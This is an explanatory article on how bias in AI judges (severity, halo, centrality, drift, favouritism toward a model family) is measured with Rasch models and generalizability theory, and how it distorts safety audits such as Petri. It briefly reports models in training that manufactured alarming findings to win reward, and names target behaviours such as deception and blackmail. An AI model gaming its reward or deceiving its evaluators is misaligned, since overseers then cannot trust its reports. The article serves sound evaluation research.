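# Halo, centrality, drift and group bias in AI judges: how they are measured and what they do to safety evaluation

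## What rater effects are, and why agreement scores hide them

A rater is anyone or anything that assigns scores, such as a teacher who marks essays, a psychiatrist who grades symptoms, or an AI model that reads another model's conversations. A rater effect is a systematic pattern in the scores that comes from the rater rather than the thing scored. Researchers in educational measurement studied these effects early because an exam is unfair if a candidate's mark depends on who read the script. The same worry now applies to AI models, which developers use to score other models for harm, deception and similar failures. These scores go into the safety assessments that developers write before a release.

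### How an AI judge works

A judge is an AI model used as a rater. Its prompt contains a rubric and one response to score, which may be an essay, a reply, or the transcript of a long conversation. The rubric is a set of written instructions, usually with several criteria that the judge scores separately. The judge generates text, and a program extracts the scores from it. Only the wording of the prompt and the model's training determine what a score of 6 means, so two models with the same rubric can use the scale quite differently.

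Some judges return a verdict rather than a number. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, asked judges whether a reply broke a rule. In one case, the reply encouraged a parent to give a 10-year-old melatonin for sleep. When Claude Haiku 5.5 checked the reply against only a rule on regulated advice, it found a violation. When it checked the same reply against OpenAI's full Model Spec, the long document that contains the rule, it found none.

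A judge can also pick the better of two outputs instead of scoring each one. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to investigate other models. They first tried scoring each investigation on its own, but the models in training learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they had not established. Rosu and Wang then used a judge that read two investigations of the same model and picked the better one.

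### Petri's scoring set-up

The open-source tool Petri, for example, uses AI judges for alignment oversight, which means checking whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, released Petri in October 2025 and has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds AI evaluation software.

An audit in Petri involves an auditor, a judge and a target, which is the model being evaluated. The auditor starts from a seed, a short description of a situation to test. It invents a user, writes the target's system prompt, simulates tools and carries on a conversation of up to 30 turns by default. If an approach fails, it can roll the conversation back and try another. The judge then reads the transcript, including abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on every criterion. For each score above 1, it writes a justification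 that cites particular messages.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, Petri's main documentation, gives 38 built-in criteria and more than 170 seeds. The released version at the end of May 2026 was 3.0.9. Older descriptions give other figures. For example, *Scorer*, a documentation page for an earlier version, lists 36 criteria. Users can also select a subset of the criteria or write their own.

A higher score is worse on most criteria, such as whether the target deceived its user, flattered the user unprompted, used blackmail or did something concretely dangerous. On a few, such as whether the target behaved admirably, a higher score is better. Other criteria concern the quality of the audit, including whether the target recognised that it was being tested.

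Safety evaluations rely on these numbers. Anthropic has used Petri in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute made it a major part of its tests of models' tendency to sabotage AI research. Anthropic relied on scores from an automated behavioural audit when it described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date. Judges also monitor models already in use. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a model-based reviewer as one layer of the company's internal monitoring, between probes that read a model's activations and an agent that investigates further.

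### True scores, reference scores and severity

A rater's error is the difference between the score they give a response and its true score, which is the average the response would get from an unlimited number of scorings by competent raters who apply the rubric as its authors meant it. Nobody can observe a true score, so researchers use a reference score instead, which may be one human's rating, the mean of several, or the consensus of an expert panel. Reference scores contain errors too, and these carry over into any estimate of a judge's error that is based on them.

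Severity is a rater's constant tendency to score lower than the reference. A rater with negative severity scores higher, and the usual word for that is lenient. In symbols, if response *i* has true score *T* and judge *j* has severity *s*, the observed score is

X_ij = T_i − s_j + e_ij

where *e* is whatever error remains. The many-facet Rasch model expresses the same idea in log-odds.

In the technical sense, a severe rater gives low scores, whether or not it is strict. A severe essay marker is also harsh in the everyday sense. On most of Petri's criteria, though, a high score means bad behaviour, so a severe judge makes the target look safer than it is.

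Treating a judge's severity as constant is also an idealisation. Liao and colleagues found that judges often missed violations when checking a large ruleset that they had flagged when checking the relevant rule alone. The reverse almost never happened, and the inconsistency grew with the size of the ruleset in every model they tested. Their judges gave verdicts rather than scores from 1 to 10, but the finding suggests that a severity estimate from a short rubric may not apply to a rubric with 38 criteria.

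### Halo, centrality, drift and differential rater functioning

Severity moves all of a rater's scores together. The other effects distort the pattern of the scores.

Halo occurs when one impression of a response affects a judge's scores on all the criteria, making them more alike than the response warrants. Suppose a target flatters its user shamelessly but tells no lies. A judge prone to halo gives it an 8 for sycophancy and a 7 for deception.

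Centrality is a rater's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale, which shrinks the differences between the scores it gives. If one target blackmails an engineer and deserves a 9, and another behaves well and deserves a 1, a judge with strong centrality might give them a 6 and a 4.

Drift is a change over time in how a rater scores the same response. For example, a company updates its judge model in June, and a transcript that got a 7 for deception in May now gets a 5. The next model audited will look more honest than the previous one, even if the two behave identically.

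Differential rater functioning means that a rater scores responses from some groups more severely than responses of the same true quality from others. For example, a judge might give identical misbehaviour a lower score in transcripts from its own model family. In the October 2025 pilot of Petri, which covered 14 models and 111 seeds, Anthropic ranked Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the lowest-risk frontier model, slightly ahead of GPT-5. A judge with a mild bias toward either family could create or erase a lead of that size.

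### What correlation and weighted kappa register

People who validate a judge usually compare its scores with human scores and report an agreement statistic. Two are common.

Pearson's correlation, written *r*, is the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1. The calculation subtracts each rater's own mean, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change *r*. Dividing by the standard deviations removes the effect of uniformly stretching or compressing the scale. The result measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores along a straight line. Correlation therefore reflects noise and disagreements about which response is worse, but not severity.

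Quadratically weighted kappa works on the squared differences between the two raters' scores. It divides the average squared difference by the average one would expect if the same scores came in random pairs, and subtracts the result from 1. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. A little algebra turns this into

κ = 2·cov(X, Y) / (var(X) + var(Y) + (mean of X − mean of Y)²)

The gap between the two means sits in the denominator, so severity does lower kappa, whichever way it runs.

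In an invented example, a human and three judges rate five transcripts for deception on a scale from 1 to 10. Judge A always scores one point above the human, Judge B one point below, and Judge C two points below.

| | Human | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Transcript 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 3 |
| Transcript 3 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Transcript 4 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
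| Transcript 5 | 9 | 10 | 8 | 7 |
| Correlation with human | | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Weighted kappa with human | | .89 | .89 | .67 |
| Transcripts at 6 or higher | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |

All three judges correlate perfectly with the human, yet A and C differ by three points on every transcript. Kappa distinguishes C from the other two but doesn't distinguish A from B, although A puts twice as many transcripts at 6 or higher as B does. C's kappa of .67 also doesn't show what is wrong with C, because a judge with no severity, the same spread of scores as the human and a correlation of .67 would get the same kappa. An analyst could correct C by adding two points to every score, but no such correction exists for the other judge, whose scores are noisy.

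These statistics can miss the other rater effects for a different reason. Researchers typically compute agreement for one criterion or for the total, on one batch of responses, with all groups pooled. Halo concerns how scores on different criteria relate to each other, and drift concerns how scoring changes from one batch to the next. If the judge scores a small group of responses unfairly, the pooled figure may hardly change.

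Whether severity does harm depends on how people use the scores. In *Interpreting Results*, its guide to Petri's output, Meridian Labs advises users to look at differences between runs rather than absolute scores, since judges "are not perfectly calibrated across dimensions" but are reasonably consistent within one rubric. This is sound advice for severity in the strict sense, which adds a constant to a judge's scores. If the same judge scores two targets with the same rubric, subtracting one mean from the other removes the constant. It also cancels out when a judge chooses between two responses.

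A judge's severity affects counts of scores above a threshold, and developers publish such counts. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviewed each audit transcript, and a judge scored from 1 to 10 how far awareness of being in a test shaped the model's choices. Anthropic reported that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher for Mythos 5.2, against 36% for Opus 5.5. If the judge were one point more severe, every transcript that scored exactly 6 would fall out of the count. Both percentages would drop, and the gap between them could widen, narrow or disappear, depending on how many sixes each model had.

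### The August 2026 essay audit

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured how much real judges' scores differ, using student essays that humans had already scored. The Portuguese set has 977 practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Its rubric has five criteria, each scored from 0 to 200 in steps of 40, for a maximum total of 1,000. The English set has 1,400 essays, 350 from each of four writing tasks, taken from ASAP, a public corpus from a 2012 scoring competition. Two trained raters had independently scored every English essay.

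The panel had 12 judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Qwen, ranging from cheap models to expensive ones. Each judge scored each essay three times, and some cheap judges scored a subset five times. This is a crossed design, in which every rater scores every response. Studies of human raters rarely use one because it is too expensive to pay a dozen people to read a thousand essays three times. This study made 110,571 calls to the models and cost about $460. The English results cover only 11 judges because the provider withdrew access to Claude Sonnet 4 between the Portuguese and English rounds.

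Sunkavalli pre-registered the study, fixing the hypotheses and the rules for deciding them before he collected data. He amended the plan once, after an outside design review and before computing any confirmatory statistic, and he lists the later deviations that affected an analysis or a claim. He kept the record of the original plan in his own version-control system, so readers have to trust him about its date. He added tests of remedies and a second analysis of halo after registration, so those results are exploratory.

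On the Portuguese essays, the judges' average scores spanned 219 points, from 189 below the human reference (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 above it (Llama 3.3 70B, the only lenient judge). That averages about 44 points on each of the five criteria, which is more than one full step of the rubric. Resampling the essays gave a 95% confidence interval of 212 to 226 points for the span, so chance in the selection of essays does not explain it.

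All 12 correlations with the human scores lay between .47 and .56. Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both reached .53, though their average scores were 149 points apart. Weighted kappa responds to severity, so it ranged more widely, from .18 to .38, but it was a poor guide to the size of the offset. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 had kappas of .33 and .32, but Nova scored 23 points below the reference and Haiku scored 137 points below.

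The correlations are low partly because the human ratings used as the reference are themselves inconsistent. On the English essays, the best AI judge for each task correlated at .51 to .69 with one trained rater, while a second trained rater correlated at .62 to .77 with the first. On one of the four tasks, the best judge correlated more strongly with the first rater than the second rater did.

The English data also allow a comparison with human differences in severity. On average, the two trained raters differed by at most 1% of the score range, while the 11 judges spanned 15 to 33% of it. Every judge scored below the humans on every task. Comparing the extremes of 11 judges with a single pair of humans exaggerates the contrast, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large for the judges as for the trained pair.

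Severity depends on both the judge and the prompt. When Sunkavalli reworded the Portuguese rubric, the order of the judges from lenient to severe stayed nearly the same, with a rank correlation of .89. When he reworded the English rubric, the correlation was .56, below his criterion of .8, so which judge is harshest in English depends a good deal on the phrasing. Setting the models' randomness to zero had little effect, moving no judge's average by more than 9 points. On some essay tasks, a judge's severity also changed with the quality of the essay, so a single constant cannot capture it.

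One of the pre-registered tests went against the expectation that severity would change how judges compare with each other. Sunkavalli estimated each judge's severity on half of the essays, removed it from the scores of the other half and ranked the judges by kappa before and after. Some neighbouring judges swapped places, but the largest reversal was .029. Chance alone could produce reversals of up to .107, so the test could not have detected an effect smaller than about .11. Within that limit, severity did not change which judge looked best, though it strongly affected whether a given essay passed.

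The Portuguese reference is the weakest part of the audit. It comes from websites where students submit practice essays for correction, and the corpus gives one set of scores per essay, with no record of who assigned them or how many people did. This weakens any claim that Sonnet 4.6 is 189 points too harsh, but it doesn't affect the 219-point span, which is the same when each judge is measured against the panel average. All the judges also ran on Amazon Bedrock, so the audit cannot separate a model's own severity from any effect of the platform. A cap on output length kept the judges from writing out their reasons before scoring, whereas Petri's judge has to justify its scores.

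The largest gap is between essays and safety transcripts. An essay marker has a settled rubric and a long tradition of human marking to draw on, while a judge in Petri reads a conversation with simulated tools and abandoned branches and scores it for things like deception, where there is much less established practice. The 219 points don't directly measure how far two judges would diverge on such transcripts. Developers could measure that without human reference scores by having several judges score the same transcripts. Anthropic collected such scores for Petri 2.0 in January 2026, when Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 each judged every transcript from audits of 10 target models.

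## The many-facet Rasch model: separating the rater from what is rated

A rater's average score depends on both the rater's severity and the quality of the responses it scored. Thomas Eckes gives an example in the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a guide for language examiners. On TestDaF, a test of German as a foreign language, 18 trained raters marked essays on a scale from 2 to 5. Raters 10 and 14 had nearly the same average, 3.48 and 3.45, but Rater 14 was one of the harshest in the group and had read better essays. Eckes estimates that if both had read essays of average quality, Rater 10 would have averaged 3.94 and Rater 14 would have averaged 3.15.

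Eckes separated the two influences with a many-facet Rasch model. A facet is one source of variation in a scoring design, such as raters, criteria or occasions. The mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for tests with two facets, people and questions. In 1989 John Linacre extended it to any number of facets, and his program Facets, which Eckes used, estimates all the model's terms at once.

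### The equation

Take response *i*, criterion *c* and judge *j*, and let P_k be the probability that the judge gives score *k*. The model is

ln(P_k / P_k−1) = θ_i − δ_c − s_j − τ_k

The left side is the log-odds of a score of *k* rather than the score just below it. A value of 0 means that the two scores are equally likely, and a value of 1 means that the higher score is about 2.7 times as likely. The unit is the logit, and all four terms on the right use it:

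- θ_i is the quality of the response. On most of Petri's criteria a high score is bad, so there "quality" means how much misbehaviour the transcript contains.
- δ_c is the difficulty of the criterion, or how hard it is to get a high score on it. Blackmail would probably be a difficult criterion in this sense, and sycophancy an easier one.
- s_j is the judge's severity, now in logits rather than points.
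- τ_k is the threshold for the step from *k*−1 to *k*. A scale from 1 to 10 has nine steps, and they need not be equally wide. The step from 5 to 6 may take a much bigger change in behaviour than the step from 9 to 10.

The many-facet Rasch model adds its terms together. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, in the Facets manual, states the further assumption that each rater acts as an independent expert and not as a "scoring machine". AI judges fit this assumption poorly. If an AI judge scores the same transcript three times and gives nearly the same score each time, the repeats are not three independent opinions, and an analysis that counts them as such will overstate its precision.

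### A worked example

Suppose a judge scores a response from 0 to 2. The response has quality 1, the criterion has difficulty 0, and the thresholds are −1 and +1. The judge is somewhat severe, at 0.5.

The log-odds of a 1 over a 0 are 1 − 0 − 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5, so a 1 is 4.48 times as likely as a 0. The log-odds of a 2 over a 1 are 1 − 0 − 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so a 2 is 0.61 times as likely as a 1. The probabilities of a 0, 1 and 2 are therefore in the ratio 1 : 4.48 : 2.72. Dividing each number by the total, 8.20, gives the first column of probabilities below. The other columns repeat the calculation for an average judge and a lenient one.

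| | Severity 0.5 | Severity 0 | Severity −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0 | .12 | .06 | .03 |
| Probability of 1 | .55 | .47 | .37 |
| Probability of 2 | .33 | .47 | .60 |
| Expected score | 1.21 | 1.40 | 1.57 |

The severe and lenient judges differ by one logit, which here is 0.36 points. For a response of quality 4, the same two judges' expected scores would be 1.92 and 1.97, only 0.05 apart, because both are close to the top of the scale. Severity can therefore be constant in logits while its effect in points varies from response to response.

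The middle column gives what Rasch analysts call a fair score, the expected score from a judge of average severity. In the TestDaF data, the two harshest raters gave one candidate's essay an average of 4.33, which rounds to level 4. The fair score was 4.84, which rounds to level 5. Using fair scores would have changed the level of 53 candidates (17%).

### Why raters need responses in common

Suppose Judges A and B score one batch of transcripts, and Judges C and D score another. If we add 1 to the quality of every transcript in the second batch and 1 to the severity of C and D, the additions cancel in the equation, so every probability stays the same. We therefore can't tell from the scores, however many there are, whether the second batch contains good responses scored by severe judges or poorer responses scored by milder ones.

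Having judges score some of the same responses removes the ambiguity. If C also scores some of the first batch, the model can estimate both C's severity relative to A and B and the difference between the batches. The links can be indirect, with A sharing responses with B and B with C. In the TestDaF study, most essays had two raters, but the pairings alone would have left 17 of the 18 raters in three unconnected groups. The organisers linked the groups by having the remaining rater, Rater 06, mark two essays from each of the other raters' piles.

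Developers can usually run a crossed design, which links all the judges within one study. But if they change the judge between last year's audit and this year's, they risk comparing audits that aren't linked. Having the new judge rescore some of the old transcripts would link them.

In *Systematic Comparison of Two Approaches for Evaluating and Using Rater-Mediated Performance Assessments*, Niu, Bradley and colleagues applied the model to DICES, a set of human ratings of how safe chatbot conversations are. They advise checking both the links and the fit of the model before interpreting any severity estimate, because a failure of either can invalidate the adjustment.

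### Where the zero of severity comes from

The same cancellation applies across a whole data set. Adding 1 to every quality and every severity leaves the predicted scores unchanged, so the scores alone can't show whether a panel of judges is severe as a whole. Analysts have to choose a zero point, and they usually set the panel's average severity to 0.

Under this convention, "lenient" only means more lenient than the other judges. In Sunkavalli's audit of Portuguese essays, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite scored slightly below the human reference, but most of the panel was even harsher, so an analysis that centred severity on the panel would classify Nova as lenient.

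An analyst needs human scores to measure how severe AI judges are by human standards. For nine AI raters of hate speech, *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fixed the comments' scores and the criteria's difficulties at values from human data, and estimated only the AI raters' severities and the thresholds. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one model to human raters of summaries and another to AI raters. Separate fits show how raters differ within each group, but each fit has its own zero, so a severity of 0.5 in one group can't be compared with a severity of 0.5 in the other without a further link.

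### Residuals, infit and outfit

Once Facets has estimated the terms, it can compute an expected score for every combination of judge, response and criterion. The residual is the observed score minus the expected score. In the worked example, the severe judge's expected score was 1.21, so an actual score of 0 leaves a residual of −1.21. Dividing this by 0.64, the standard deviation of the judge's scores under the model, gives a standardised residual of −1.9. Eckes treats values beyond ±2 as significantly unexpected, so this one is just within that range.

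Two statistics summarise a rater's residuals. Outfit is the plain average of the squared standardised residuals. Infit is a weighted average of the same squares, with more weight on scores that have a larger variance under the model. It equals the sum of the squared raw residuals divided by the sum of those variances. Both statistics have an expected value of 1.

Outfit is better than infit at detecting a rare, large mistake by a normally reliable judge. Suppose the severe judge gives a 0 to the response of quality 4, where its expected score was 1.92. The standardised residual is about −7, and its square is about 50. In a batch of 100 scores, this one mistake raises outfit by 0.5, but it raises infit by only 0.09 if the other 99 responses resemble the one in the worked example. Infit responds more to inconsistency across all of a rater's scores.

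A value well above 1 means the rater is more erratic than the model predicts, and one well below 1 means the scores are too predictable. Linacre suggests accepting values from 0.5 to 1.5, and stricter analysts use 0.7 to 1.3. Low values can accompany centrality or halo, though Jin and Eckes (2022) found infit unsuitable for identifying centrality.

A rater can fit the model well and still be inaccurate. The harshest TestDaF rater had an infit of 0.93, close to ideal, because the rater was consistently harsh.

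### Terms for the other rater effects

The basic equation describes each judge with a single number, its severity. It has no terms for centrality, drift, halo or differential rater functioning, so these effects end up in the residuals or distort the other estimates, and the analyst has to look for each one separately.

| Effect | What the analyst adds | Sign of the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | Nothing; s_j is already there | Lower scores throughout |
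| Centrality | Thresholds for each judge, τ_jk instead of τ_k | Thresholds further apart than other judges' |
| Drift | A time term and a judge-by-time term | Severity changes between periods |
| Differential rater functioning | A group term and a judge-by-group term | Severity changes between groups |
| Halo | Correlations between residuals on different criteria | High residuals on one criterion accompany high residuals on others |

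Thresholds capture centrality because they determine how wide the middle of the scale is. In the worked example, a judge of severity 0 has an expected score of 1.40 for a response of quality 1 and 0.60 for a response of quality −1, a gap of 0.81 before rounding. If the judge's severity stays at 0 but its own thresholds are −3 and +3, the expected scores become 1.10 and 0.90, and the gap shrinks to 0.20.

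Estimating separate thresholds for each judge takes a lot of data. Linacre recommends at least 10 observations in each category, and that minimum now applies to each judge separately. If few transcripts in an audit deserve a 9 or 10, the estimates of the top thresholds will be very imprecise. Eckes and Jin (2021) used a model with fewer parameters, which adds only one centrality parameter per rater.

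A time term alone models drift only as a change in the average score from one period to the next. Adding a judge-by-time term shows which judge changed. A simpler method for AI judges is to enter the May and June versions of a judge as two raters. Linacre recommends the same for a human rater whose marking had to be corrected midway. Both methods require some of the same responses to be scored in both periods.

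The judge-by-group term measures whether a judge is more severe with one group than its overall severity would predict. Eckes tested whether any TestDaF rater treated men and women differently, and no rater's result was close to significant. Women scored 0.66 logits higher than men overall, but the group term accounted for that difference. The scores would have looked the same if all the raters had favoured women equally, but Eckes could treat the difference as real because earlier research had also found that women write slightly better on average.

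This matters more in safety evaluation, where the groups might be model families. Whether one developer's models are more deceptive than another's is what the audit is meant to measure, so nobody knows it beforehand. A judge-by-group term can show that one judge is more lenient toward a family than the other judges are, but it can't detect leniency that all the judges share.

Halo has no term in the table because it concerns how a judge's scores on different criteria move together. After fitting the model, the analyst checks whether the residuals, the differences between actual and expected scores, are correlated across criteria. For example, a judge that scored a transcript higher than expected for sycophancy may also tend to score it higher than expected for deception. This can indicate halo, but it can also occur because the basic model assumes that all the criteria measure one underlying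 quality, which is doubtful for a rubric as varied as Petri's. If that assumption is wrong, two closely related criteria will have correlated residuals even with a perfect judge. Eckes and Jin (2022) tried a model with a halo parameter for each rater, but it fitted their essay data no better than the basic model.

A judge can be severe on one criterion and lenient on another. A judge-by-criterion term measures this, which is useful for long rubrics. In the TestDaF study, which had only three criteria, trained raters departed substantially from their overall severity in 18.5% of the 54 rater-criterion combinations, compared with 3.9% of the 611 rater-candidate combinations. The *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) combines such a term with separate thresholds for each rater. It also includes a variance for each rater, which measures how much the rater's severity fluctuates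 between the people being rated.

### The UK AI Security Institute's regression framework

Most of these terms also fit into an ordinary regression. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed such a framework at the UK's AI Security Institute, so that researchers could evaluate a model and check their judge in one analysis. For a score from 1 to 10, the equation is

ln[P(score ≤ k) / P(score > k)] = c_k − φ

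The cutpoints c_k play the same role as the thresholds in the Rasch model. φ is the sum of the effects the researcher includes, such as those of the grader, the target, the question or the length of the answer. The log-odds compare all scores up to *k* with all scores above it, whereas the Rasch model compares neighbouring scores. Dubois and colleagues use Bayesian estimation, which gives a range of plausible values for every effect. With several graders, they can also treat each one's severity as a draw from a distribution for its type, human or AI. The estimate for a grader with few scores then also uses data from the other graders.

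A grader-by-target term tests whether judges favour models from their own family. This is differential rater functioning with model families as the groups.

The framework can also separate severity from noise, which an agreement statistic alone can't do. In one example, Dubois and colleagues computed Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement statistic for any number of raters, and got a value below zero, meaning agreement was worse than chance. When they removed each grader's severity from the fitted model and generated new scores, alpha rose substantially, so most of the disagreement had come from severity.

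All the examples use simulated data about a fictional researcher who marks 100 answers and wonders whether to trust her autograder. They show how to run and read the analysis but give no evidence about real judges. Even in the simulation, the test for family favouritism was inconclusive because the key intervals partly overlapped. Dubois and colleagues write that a firmer conclusion would need more data.

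The published models also give every grader the same cutpoints, so they have no term for a judge's tendency to avoid the ends of the scale. A researcher who suspects centrality would need to fit separate cutpoints for each grader.

### The dispute over discrimination

Discrimination is how sharply a rater's scores rise as quality rises. In the Rasch equation, θ has the same coefficient, 1, for every rater, so under the model all raters discriminate equally well. Other models in item response theory, the wider family of statistical models for test data, let the coefficient vary from rater to rater.

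Suppose two judges decide whether responses pass. Judge A's log-odds of a pass are 2θ and Judge B's are 0.5θ, where θ is the response's quality. A passes a response of quality 1 88% of the time, and B passes it 62% of the time. For a response of quality −1, the figures are 12% and 38%. B is harsher on good responses and more lenient on poor ones, so neither judge can be called more severe overall. Their curves of pass probability against quality cross, which can't happen under the Rasch model. *Rasch Measurement v. Item Response Theory* (Stemler and Naples, 2021) discusses the same crossing for test questions.

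Rasch practitioners exclude crossing curves on purpose. When the model holds, a response's total score contains all the information about its quality, and comparisons between responses don't depend on which judges scored them. If the data don't fit, practitioners conclude that a rater, a criterion or the rubric is faulty and try to fix it. *Meaningfulness, Measurement and Item Response Theory (IRT)* describes this as a choice between fitting data to models and fitting models to data. Wright (1992), in *IRT in the 1990s*, opened a debate on the subject by rejecting the label "one-parameter model", since the Rasch model has one parameter for the person and another for the question.

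Critics reply that good fit doesn't show that the Rasch model is the right one. According to *Rasch still does not fit*, the Rasch model is one of infinitely many an analyst could use. Another model with a single underlying quality can fit the same data just as well and give very different estimates for individuals. The Rasch model's advantages therefore depend on an assumption that the data may be unable to confirm.

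Some researchers keep the many-facet structure but relax the assumption. Uto and Ueno, in *A generalized many-facet Rasch model and its Bayesian estimation*, give raters separate parameters for severity, consistency and restriction of range. However, a model that lets discrimination vary also gives more weight to raters who discriminate better. *A Differential Index Measuring Rater's Capability in Educational Assessment* (2025) warns that, without a limit, one rater could count as 100 times as informative as another, which makes the estimates unstable, so it caps discrimination at 1.

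For AI judges, the better choice depends on whether the analyst can still change the judge. A developer building a judge can rewrite its prompt or replace the model, so it is useful to treat misfit as a fault to repair. Someone analysing existing scores can't do that, and has more reason to let discrimination vary. It is uncertain how much real judges differ in discrimination. In Sunkavalli's Portuguese data, all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, which gives no sign of large differences, but this is a weak test because the human scores are noisy.

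### An item-response study of seven judges

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, let discrimination vary between different wordings of a judge's prompt. They gave each judge four versions of the same prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. Their graded response model is

P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p(θ_i − β_pk)))

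Each prompt version *p* has its own discrimination α and thresholds β, but all four versions share the same estimate of each response's quality θ. Choi and colleagues considered the partial credit model, a Rasch model with separate thresholds for each item, but rejected it because it assumes equal discrimination.

They tested seven judges from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on summaries, chatbot replies and generated images. A judge had to meet two standards before they compared it with humans. First, its marginal reliability, the share of variance in the quality estimates that isn't estimation error, had to be at least .7. The second standard was prompt consistency. For each prompt, they measured how much estimated quality varied among responses with the same score, then averaged the result over all the scores. This average could vary by no more than about 10% between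 prompts.

No judge met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on three of the four criteria for summaries but failed on coherence because its results depended too much on the prompt. On images, all the judges had reliabilities of .80 or higher, but none was consistent across prompts. So a judge can look precise with any one prompt and still be sensitive to small changes in wording.

More detailed instructions usually improved consistency on chatbot replies, and Choi and colleagues report a further gain from asking judges to reason before scoring. But GPT-4o-mini became less consistent on all five criteria when it had to reason first.

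The consistency measure doesn't detect changes in severity. If a typo made a judge lower every score by one point, the same responses would still be grouped together under a lower score. Their quality would vary as much as before, so the judge would look perfectly consistent. The change would show up in the thresholds, which Choi and colleagues estimate but don't use in any of their four summary measures.

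Choi and colleagues' comparison of the judge with humans has a related problem. They say a large distance between the judge's and the humans' quality distributions can mean that the judge is stricter or more lenient than people, but this distance would barely reflect a constant difference in severity. They estimate quality separately from each set of scores, and set the zero of the scale by assuming that quality has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Both distributions therefore have a mean near 0, and a constant difference in severity would go almost entirely into the thresholds.

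## Generalizability theory: how much of a score comes from the judge

A many-facet Rasch model estimates how severe each judge is. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, usually treats the judges as a sample from a larger pool and is used to estimate how much the scores would change with other judges from that pool. Researchers divide the variance of the scores among its sources, then use the result to predict how reliable another design would be, such as one with three judges instead of one.

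### Dividing the variance

Suppose every judge scores every response several times. The score that judge *j* gives response *i* on repeat *r* is

X_ijr = μ + t_i − s_j + d_ij + e_ijr

Here μ is the overall average, and the other terms are:

- t_i is how far the response's average, over all judges in the pool, lies above or below μ.
- s_j is the judge's severity, in points rather than logits.
- d_ij is the judge-by-response interaction. If a judge of average severity gives a transcript an 8 for deception and the other judges give it a 4, the interaction is large.
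- e_ijr is the change from one repeat to the next.

If the terms are independent, the variance of a single score is the sum of their variances, which analysts call variance components:

σ²_X = σ²_t + σ²_s + σ²_d + σ²_e

A crossed design lets the analyst estimate them one at a time. Repeated scores from the same judge for the same response differ only in *e*, so their spread gives σ²_e. The analyst then averages over the repeats and subtracts each judge's and each response's average. This leaves the interaction plus some noise, which the analyst can correct for because σ²_e is known. After a similar correction, the spread of the judges' averages gives σ²_s and that of the responses' averages gives σ²_t. If each judge scores each response only once, the analyst can't separate the interaction from the noise.

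The term t_i is an average over judges, so it equals the true score only if the judges' errors cancel out. If every judge in the pool rewards long answers, that preference counts as a real difference between responses.

### The coefficients for ranking and for absolute decisions

If an analyst averages the scores of n_j judges who each score n_r times, two kinds of error variance matter:

relative error: σ²_δ = σ²_d / n_j + σ²_e / (n_j n_r)

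absolute error: σ²_Δ = σ²_δ + σ²_s / n_j

Each gives a coefficient between 0 and 1:

for ranking: Eρ² = σ²_t / (σ²_t + σ²_δ)

for absolute decisions: Φ = σ²_t / (σ²_t + σ²_Δ)

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026), a tutorial on AI raters, recommends the first coefficient for ranking responses or correlating their scores with another variable. It recommends the second when the level of the score matters, such as when there is a pass mark. Researchers often aim for a coefficient of at least .80.

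Severity enters only the second coefficient because it can move responses across a threshold but doesn't change their order. This holds only if the same judges score every response. If Judge A scores half the responses and Judge B the other half, a difference in severity changes the order, so σ²_s belongs in both coefficients.

The number of repeats divides only σ²_e, so more repeats reduce noise but not severity or the interaction, which only more judges can reduce.

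### The essay audit's variance table

Sunkavalli estimated these components for the Portuguese essays in his audit, which 12 judges each scored three times. The essays covered eight topics, so he also estimated how much a judge's severity changed with the topic.

| Source | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and their topics | 14,552 | 60.2% |
| Judges | 4,048 | 16.7% |
| Judge by topic | 245 | 1.0% |
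| Judge by essay | 3,471 | 14.3% |
| Replication | 1,877 | 7.8% |

On the 1,000-point scale, the standard deviation is about 64 points for judge severity, 59 for the judge-by-essay interaction and 43 for repeated scoring.

Sunkavalli did not report the values in the next table, which are calculated from these components. For one judge scoring once, for example, the absolute coefficient is 14,552 divided by the total of 24,193, or .60. The ranking coefficient omits the 4,048 for judges from that total.

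| Design | Ranking | Absolute decisions | Typical absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge, once | .72 | .60 | 98 points |
| One judge, three times | .77 | .63 | 92 points |
| One judge, unlimited repeats | .80 | .65 | 88 points |
| Three judges, once each | .89 | .82 | 57 points |

Scoring an essay once with each of three judges is much more reliable than scoring it three times with one judge, though both take three calls. Even unlimited repeats by a single judge don't raise the absolute coefficient above .65.

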